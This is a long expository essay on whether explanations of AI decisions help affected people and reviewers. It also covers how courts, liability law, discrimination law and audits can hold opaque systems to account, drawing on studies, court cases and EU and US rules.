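Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin measured the effect on appeals directly. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine losing a court case in which the judge had used AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. A press release of 10 November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

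| Measure | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The two kinds of explanation reduced the intention to appeal by almost the same amount, 0.80 and 0.93 points. These drops are substantial on a scale from 1 to 7, although the average participant was still slightly inclined to appeal. The similarity is odd from a lawyer's point of view, because people could hardly learn from a general account of the AI whether the ruling in their own case was wrong.

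Whether a drop in appeals is good depends on who stops appealing. The example below uses invented numbers. Suppose a court rules against 1,000 people, and 100 of those rulings are wrong.

| | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 sound rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Explanation that calms everyone equally | 45 | 405 | 450 |
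| Explanation that helps people recognise a wrong ruling | 80 | 270 | 350 |

Both explanations reduce the total number of appeals. The calming one leaves 15 more wrong rulings in place, while the informative one brings 20 more wrong rulings to a higher court and lets 270 people avoid a hopeless appeal. The Dublin averages are consistent with either case because they do not separate wrong rulings from sound ones.

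The release gives some reason to suspect that these explanations were the calming kind. They raised trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the effect. A court could produce that feeling with a polite but inaccurate explanation.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two values in contesting a ruling: correcting errors and respecting the dignity of the people involved. A court that discourages someone from making a justified appeal clearly fails to correct an error. If its explanation misled her, it also does badly at respecting her dignity, because it took away a decision she was entitled to make. If a frank explanation persuades her that the ruling was right, she loses nothing by not appealing.

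There is similar evidence from real defendants, though without AI. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* reports the answers of 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases. Those who felt more fairly treated at their hearing trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome. The link with protest was fairly strong, with each standard deviation increase in felt fairness associated with a decrease of 0.45 in the intention to protest. However, defendants who got a mild sentence may also have remembered the hearing more kindly, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

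### Recognising a bad reason

People can often recognise an unfair ground for a decision if the explanation includes it. In 2019 Jonathan Dodge and colleagues showed 160 people a model's predictions about reoffending. Some defendants would have received a different prediction if they had been of another race, and participants were best at noticing this when the explanation included it. General descriptions of the model helped less.

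Even knowledgeable people can miss an unfair ground if the explanation omits it. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani reported in 2020 that people familiar with bail decisions were far more likely to trust a model that used race and sex when its explanation mentioned only facts correlated with those traits. The explanation matched most of the model's outputs, so nothing in it looked wrong. An applicant's good judgement will not protect her from this as long as the bank chooses the explanation.

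Trust may also have little to do with understanding. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), participants' views of how fair a procedure was correlated strongly with their trust in the decision-maker (0.78), but only weakly with their understanding of the explanation (0.23, not statistically significant). People who knew more about AI gave higher ratings for both fairness and trust. The study was small, but it suggests that a bank could raise its customers' trust without improving their understanding.

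Fairness ratings also don't show whether a reason is useful. The mother who wanted a daycare place could act on the counterfactual letter by applying to centres further away. The causal letter told her that her chosen centres were full, which she could not change. Participants still rated the causal letter about 0.4 points fairer in that scenario, perhaps because the counterfactual letter seemed to blame her for choosing badly. For the asylum seeker, the counterfactual letter scored slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance. An office that chose its letters by satisfaction ratings might choose the less helpful one.

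A factor that someone cannot change, such as her age, may still be the one she most needs to know about for a discrimination claim. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that affected people also need the justification behind a system, partly because it helps them choose a suitable way to contest the result, such as asking for a correction or going to court.

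### Does the reviewer catch the mistake?

Researchers call it *over-reliance* when someone accepts a wrong result from an AI system or lets it make a decision they should have made themselves. An explanation is supposed to prevent this by showing the person where the model went wrong.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the idea in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two facts or eight, and participants saw either how it calculated the price or only the result. Some of its predictions were far off. In the 2018 version of the paper, the two-fact model predicted $1.19 million for an apartment whose actual price was $649,000.

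Participants who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting what it would do. But they followed its advice no more closely than the others did, and seeing the workings made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspect information overload, with people paying less attention to the apartment because they were busy reading the weights.

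This weakens one argument for readable models, Rudin's hope that a judge who can read a model will notice what it leaves out. It is not evidence against having an expert study the model for a week before anyone uses it, because the participants had only moments for each apartment. Their position was closer to that of a caseworker with a long queue.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, such as judging whether a review was positive and answering questions from a law school entrance test. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

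Explanations can change the kind of errors a reviewer makes without changing her accuracy, and that shift matters a great deal in law. Suppose a model's only errors on 100 benefit claims are 20 refusals of people who qualify. The reviewer corrects 10 of them but also overturns 10 correct refusals, so 20 final decisions are wrong. With explanations she defers to the model more, correcting only 6 wrong refusals and overturning only 6 correct ones. The total is still 20 errors, but 14 people are now refused a benefit they are entitled to, up from 10.

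In a 2022 review of experiments, Max Schemmer and colleagues concluded that people did better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but no better than with the same advice unexplained. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) also notes that people working with AI often fail to outperform the AI alone, and that people with less expertise are more prone to over-reliance.

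Even experts do not always benefit from explanations. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly on their own. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with images highlighting what the model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without the model, and the 2.2-point difference between the two falls could be due to chance. Some images highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but this rarely kept the clinicians from being misled.

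### Text persuades, checking helps

Fluent explanations from a language model may be especially risky. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. The paper itself suggests showing supporting explanations only when a user trusts the system too little, which could help a reviewer who ignores good advice. According to *AI Knows Best?*, people are more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflict, but two wrong explanations that agree can doubly mislead them.

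Other kinds of help have worked better than explanations in some trials. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations did not significantly improve how well people judged when to rely on the AI, but showing its level of confidence did. Reviewers can use confidence levels to decide which files to check again, but these won't expose errors the model makes with high confidence, such as being wrong about everyone from one district.

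Explanations can help when they make an answer quicker to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 in maze experiments with 731 people. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to verify, participants accepted fewer wrong answers. By this logic, a link to the payslip behind an income figure would help a caseworker more than a chart of twenty feature attributions, because she can compare the payslip with the file in seconds.

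*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts explanations with methods that make people consider the evidence for themselves. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several of these methods in 2021, such as having people decide before seeing the AI's answer. The methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. An office that asks its staff which tool they prefer may therefore buy one that helps them less.

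No single design seems to suit every task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the benefit of AI support depends on the task, and recommends measuring whether people recover from the AI's errors as well as how confident they feel. The AI Act contains little about what the people using a system need, as Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*. A bank could give its loan officers an explanation tool to comply, and find that they overrule the model less often when it is wrong.

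### Volunteers and invented refusals

Most participants in these experiments had nothing at stake. Those in the German study rated how an office had treated somebody else, and those in the Dublin study imagined losing a case. Someone facing eviction might read every line of a letter, or might be too frightened to read past the first. Saying that you intend to appeal is also easier than appealing, which takes time and often money.

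Few studies follow real complaints to their outcome, and authorities rarely collect this information themselves. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the British justice system, found that performance measures cover efficiency but not whether AI helps people deal with their legal problems (reported in Jones, 2026, *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*).

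A benefits office could test its explanations by sending different ones to randomly chosen groups of refused claimants, then counting the appeals and successful appeals in each group. If one letter halved the number of appeals without changing the number that succeeded, it would mostly have deterred people from appeals they would have lost. If successful appeals also halved, the office would have good reason to stop using that letter.

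Field experiments of this size are feasible. Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman worked with an American lender to email more than 400,000 student borrowers, telling some of them more often that they could look up their credit score. In results published in 2021, the borrowers who were told more often were slightly less likely to fall behind on their payments. The researchers measured this from credit records rather than by asking borrowers how fair the score seemed.

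## How can anyone be held to account when nobody can explain the system?

If explanations often do so little for the people who receive them, it matters whether someone can win a case without one. Courts have several ways to handle a system that nobody can explain. A court can admit an unexplained result with a warning, let the other side's expert inspect the program, or refuse to hear the evidence. It can require whoever controls the system to prove that it was sound, much as German judges now presume that a credit score caused the refusal that followed it. Or it can disregard how the system works and measure its effects on people.

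### A secret score with a warning attached

Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included three COMPAS risk scores out of ten, all high, and a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision.

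Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose method the company kept secret. His expert testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal records that went into the score, and that the judge had independent grounds for the sentence. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

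The court did bar judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to explain which other factors support the sentence. According to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), the scores must also carry warnings to the judge that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that the score describes a group and not the individual, that some studies found it disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population.

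A judge warned that a score of 8 may be too high for a Black defendant can't tell whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4, or whether this defendant's score is wrong at all. The permitted uses of the score also make the limits on it unclear. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, a judge may still consider the score when assessing whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Deciding that he can't more or less means sending him to prison. A judge can also easily meet the duty to name other factors, whatever actually decided the sentence, because almost every file contains a serious offence or a bad record.

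### Inspecting the program

In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby, and police found two guns and a ski mask. Analysts using ordinary DNA methods linked Pickett to the mask but could not interpret the samples from the guns. Prosecutors sent the data to a private company, Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program linked him to one of the guns.

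Programs like TrueAllele interpret small or mixed samples by calculating a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed DNA to the sample than if they did not. The result depends on assumptions about how often fragments of DNA disappear from a small sample or get in from elsewhere. If the suspect has a genetic variant that the sample lacks, and the program sets the probability of losing such a fragment at 20% instead of 2%, the numerator of the ratio becomes ten times larger. A mistake in that part of the code could make weak evidence look strong, and nobody could detect it from the ratio alone.

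Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code before cross-examining Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder. The trial judge refused, but the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It held that a defendant's expert may read the code and the development records under a protective order if the defendant shows a "particularized need" for them. The judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific it is; and how the court can protect the company's secrets. Pickett had met this test. Perlin had been involved in the validation studies the state relied on, and no independent study had checked whether the code correctly carried out TrueAllele's method.

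The appeal judges pointed to earlier reviews that had found faults. An inspection of a breathalyser's code in New Jersey revealed significant errors, and a 2017 review found that New York City's own DNA program did not work as intended. The judges also wrote that analysts had found errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, once they could examine its code. STRmix (2021) replied that briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software. In a later case, the State of New Jersey argued that the defence's expert had misled the court about what code reviews had found, and that the many tests of STRmix on samples with known contributors were better evidence of its reliability.

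Testing and code review can find different mistakes. If a fault appears only when four people contributed to a very small sample, 500 tests on mixtures from two or three people will never reveal it, but someone reading the code might notice it. Reading the code can't show how often the method gives a wrong answer on real casework, which requires testing. A neural network's code reveals little about any one result, so the defence would have to rely on testing.

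### Which tool and which photograph?

Francisco Arteaga's case was about facial recognition. After an armed robbery at a New Jersey shop in 2019, a state police unit searched for the robber's face and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York police, where a detective took several stills from it and identified Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees picked out his photograph, though one of them had not been in the shop during the robbery.

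The New Jersey Appellate Division (2023) ruled in June that Arteaga was entitled to the thirteen items he had requested about the software, including the source code, the error rates, every edited version of the photograph, and the full list of candidates. He never received them. According to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024), prosecutors said they could not provide the details, largely because the match had been made in another state. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty to get home to his children. The head of the state public defender's forensic unit told the Monitor that other defendants were not getting the material either.

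Three years later, in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court reduced what defendants can demand automatically. An informant who had not seen a fatal shooting recognised a man in street camera footage as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram name. Police ran the profile picture through facial recognition. One search ranked Miles eighth out of ten candidates, while pictures of him filled the top five places in another. Prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not use the match at trial.

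The judges unanimously disagreed. Prosecutors must identify the software and its known error rates, and disclose how the police used it, including the original photograph, any edited versions and the resulting matches. To get the source code, Miles must first show a particularized need for it, as Pickett did. Miles's lawyer had told the court that he did not know how helpful the code would be.

This seems a sensible division. The list that ranks Miles eighth gives his lawyer other people to investigate, and an edited photograph might discredit the search altogether. Using either doesn't require anyone to interpret the network. But the judgment lets the trial judge choose the remedy if the prosecution cannot produce the information, which was Arteaga's problem. The state police had already reported that they had no record of any search in Miles's case, so repeating the order would not help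 him much. Excluding the witnesses whom police found through the match would give prosecutors a stronger reason to keep records.

The right also belongs only to defendants. Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, asks what it leaves for everyone else. People whom police question because of a match but never charge will receive none of this material. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least eight wrongful arrests from misidentification nationwide.

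### A right to tools that people can read

In *The Right to a Glass Box*, law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that the state should use only interpretable AI against a defendant unless it can justify an exception. A defendant has a right to challenge the evidence, and disclosing a model's code does not let him do that if nobody can understand the model. Garrett and Rudin doubt that interpretable tools would generally be less accurate than black boxes.

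The case for requiring interpretable models is strong for risk scores, since a short list of rules did about as well as COMPAS on the Florida data. It is harder to make for facial recognition, because a list of rules cannot compare two faces. A court that insisted on one might push the police back towards eyewitnesses, who also make many mistakes and can't explain how they recognise a face. Even an interpretable statistical model of DNA evidence would be too difficult for most jurors, so the defendant would still need an expert.

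A general ban could also hurt innocent people. TrueAllele's analysis helped free Darryl Pinkins in 2016, after he had spent more than two decades in prison in Indiana for a rape he did not commit. One answer is to bind only the prosecution, where Garrett and Rudin place the duty. A defendant only has to raise a reasonable doubt, so a court can let him use a tool that would not be good enough to convict him.

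### An error rate in place of an explanation

American federal courts screen expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a party offers a computer's conclusion without an expert, for instance through an officer who ran a facial recognition program but does not know how it works. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to such evidence.

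The federal judiciary published a first version of a proposed evidence rule for comment in August 2025. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a revised draft that would ordinarily require a party to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. The party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. It would also have to give the other side notice.

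Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain a system's results, a court should usually find that the party has not shown the system to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe the training and prove a low error rate, so a good enough test record could replace an explanation.

A low error rate can mislead, however, if the test differs from the way the police used the tool. Suppose a program wrongly matches two different faces once in 10,000 comparisons. If the police use it to compare one photograph with a database of a million people, they should expect about 100 false matches. One item in the draft note is whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, and this may be the most important item for a database search.

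Many critics thought that the proposal's original term, "machine-generated evidence", was far too broad. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* lists the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, among them. Some critics saw no problem to solve yet, but the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts already see AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others feared that the rule would invite more such evidence. The law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

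The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance the rule for now, and the body above it agreed in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium the committee scheduled for October on whether the rule is necessary. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario is drafting its own rules on AI-generated evidence for civil cases, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

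Even if Rule 707 had been in effect, it would not have helped most of the people in these cases. It covers evidence that a party offers at trial, and Miles's prosecutors did not plan to offer the match. The federal evidence rules also generally don't apply at sentencing, where judges see risk scores. State courts, which try most criminal cases, have their own evidence rules.

### A missed tumour

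European product liability law will soon make it easier for people injured by an AI system to get compensation without an explanation of how the system works. EU member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026, to products that come onto the market after that date. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not careless, but the injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

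Suppose a hospital buys new software in 2027 to read mammograms. The software marks a woman's scan as clear, and nobody investigates further. Eleven months later, her doctors find a tumour that has spread. She sues the manufacturer. (A claim against the hospital would fall under national medical liability law.) She can't explain why the software missed the tumour, and the manufacturer's engineers probably can't either.

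Under Article 9, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a radiologist's report that the tumour is visible on the old scan. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with measures to protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a way that is easy to understand. She would ask for test results, complaints from other hospitals and the log of her scan.

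Article 10 sets out what the court must presume, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The woman shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| She shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
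| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, and she shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

If the manufacturer withholds its test results, she gets the first presumption. Suppose instead that it discloses them, and they show that the software misses 30 of 100 tumours in dense breast tissue like hers, while comparable products miss 12. The instructions give only the overall figure, 10 of 100 across all patients. These results are good evidence that the software is less safe than patients are entitled to expect, although one missed tumour would not prove a defect, since no product finds every tumour.

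They do not prove that the defect harmed *her*. If a sound product would have missed 12 of the same 30 tumours, there is a 60% chance that it would have found hers. Suppose a cancer specialist estimates a 70% chance that earlier treatment would have stopped the spread. If the two are independent, the chance that the defect caused her injury is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. A court that required her to prove that the defect more likely than not caused her injury would reject the claim, and some European courts demand more certainty.

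The presumption about causation lets the court decide her claim without anyone explaining the network. If the court finds the software defective and accepts that late diagnosis is typical of software that misses tumours, it must presume that the defect caused her harm. The manufacturer then has to disprove this, for example by showing that the cancer had already spread when the hospital took the scan.

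The disclosure rule may prove more important than the presumptions, because a company controls most of the data about its system. In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and awarded about $243 million against it. Tesla had been unable to produce key crash data, which an expert for the victims recovered from the car's computer. Under Article 10, a European claimant could ask the court to presume a defect if a manufacturer failed to disclose data it had.

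Industry groups feared during the negotiations that these rules would in effect reverse the burden of proof, and that claimants would use disclosure to seek trade secrets. The European consumer organisation BEUC wanted an outright reversal, because a patient may struggle to show even that a defect is likely. How much the rules help claimants will depend largely on how strictly courts interpret "excessively difficult" and "likely", which the directive leaves to them. A recital helps patients by stating that a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

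The larger gap is in the kinds of damage the directive covers. It compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not qualify on their own, so the directive does not cover a refused loan or benefit.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have covered some of these cases. It applied to fault-based claims, including those against whoever used the system, and would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI. If the claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough and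 that another layer of rules would create uncertainty. Consumer groups objected to the withdrawal, though BEUC had also criticised the proposal for still making the victim prove fault. That criticism was fair, since a refused borrower can hardly prove that a bank was careless with a model she has never seen. Without the directive, she can still rely on data protection law and her country's ordinary rules on damages.

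### Counting the rejections

Discrimination law has long allowed people to prove their case from results. Suppose an employer's software screens 2,000 job applicants, half of them aged 40 or over:

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 40 or over | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Dividing the 20% pass rate by the 30% pass rate gives 0.67. Since 1978, American agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A court would also want to know whether chance could explain the gap. If both groups had the same underlying pass rate of 25%, the difference between two groups of this size would usually be less than about two percentage points (one standard deviation). The actual gap of ten points is more than five times that, so chance is a very poor explanation. If each group had only 20 applicants, and 6 passed in one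 and 4 in the other, the ratio would be the same but would prove almost nothing.

The employer then has to defend the practice. For most kinds of discrimination, it must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. For age discrimination, it must show that the practice is based on a reasonable factor other than age. It can't meet either standard by arguing that the model is too complex to understand.

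The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in a 1989 case that involved no computer model. At the Danish company Danfoss, women earned 6.85% less than men on average, and employees could not tell how the company had calculated individual pay supplements. The court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

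The most prominent case testing these ideas on AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim of discriminatory effect proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

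To prove that Workday's screening software disadvantages older job applicants, Mobley needs pass rates by age, which Workday and its customers hold. The litigation has therefore been partly about reaching the stage where a court will order them to hand over the data. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about discriminatory effects, so American applicants now depend more on private suits like this one.

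Statistics can prove that a system wronged a group without proving that it wronged any particular member. In the example, 800 older applicants failed, but only 700 would have failed if they had passed at the same rate as younger applicants. Roughly 100 of the 800 lost their chance because of the disparity, and the table doesn't show which ones. Each of the 800 has about a one-in-eight chance of being among them, which is far too low to win an individual claim. The missed tumour case was easier to prove because a sound product would have caught most of the tumours missed in dense tissue.

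A person can also be wronged when the rates for different groups are equal. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates passed a written test for promotion, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state later promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that these promotions were no defence to claims by people who had failed the test, because the law protects individuals as well as groups. Similarly, if software rejects a woman because it has confused her with a namesake, every group may still have the same pass rate. She needs someone to examine her file or rerun it with the correct facts.

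### Checking the system instead of the decision

Some scholars think the law should rely mainly on checks that don't depend on anyone complaining. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such a right. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", the mistake of assuming that a legal right solves the problem even when people can't use it. They saw more promise in impact assessments, certification and better design, which can protect people who never ask for an explanation.

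Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* the same year that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They proposed using cryptography to prove that an authority applies the same rule to everyone:

1. Before it decides any cases, the authority publishes a *commitment* to its rule, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule, but the authority can't change it later.
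2. It makes similar commitments to the data in each case and to any random numbers it uses.
3. With each decision it publishes a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that lets anyone verify that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data, gives this result. The proof reveals neither.
4. If a dispute arises, a court can order the authority to open the envelopes.

The American visa lottery would suit cryptographic proofs that an authority followed its own rule. In 2011 the State Department had to cancel the results after a programming error had drawn most of the winners from the first two days of applications. If the random numbers were fixed in advance, people could check that nobody had tampered with a draw. But the proofs only establish that the authority followed its rule, so they would still be valid if the rule itself favoured early applicants or refused everyone from one district.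 To find that, somebody has to read the rule or test the outcomes.

Amsterdam used testing to find bias in Smart Check, a fairly readable model the city had built to select welfare applications for investigation. Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a live trial in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and the city dropped it. The city found these problems without any applicant having to ask for an explanation. Reading the model had not been enough to predict how it would treat people.

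An audit requirement is much weaker if each organisation decides whether it applies. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law under which employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers in 2024 and found only 18 audit reports. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer judges whether its own tool does, so a missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. In 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

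European impact assessments have a similar weakness. The GDPR requires one before high-risk data processing, but the controller writes it and generally need not publish it. From December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies and certain private deployers, including lenders that score consumers, to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights and report the results to the authority. The authority could use these assessments to choose which systems to test, if it had the staff.

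Edwards and Veale are probably right that checks such as audits can protect more people than individual explanations, provided that someone independent runs them and has the power to stop a system. But if an audit finds a 5% error rate, a person who has already lost a job or a benefit cannot tell from that figure whether her case was one of the errors. The checks are of little use to her unless her lawyer gets the results and records.

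The patient with the missed tumour needs the log of her own case, including the version of the model and the data it used, so that an expert can repeat the decision. The AI Act will require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. She learned that the tumour had been missed after eleven months, and the Product Liability Directive gives her three years from then to sue. If the hospital and the manufacturer kept their logs for only six months, the record of her scan would have been gone before she learned of the error.
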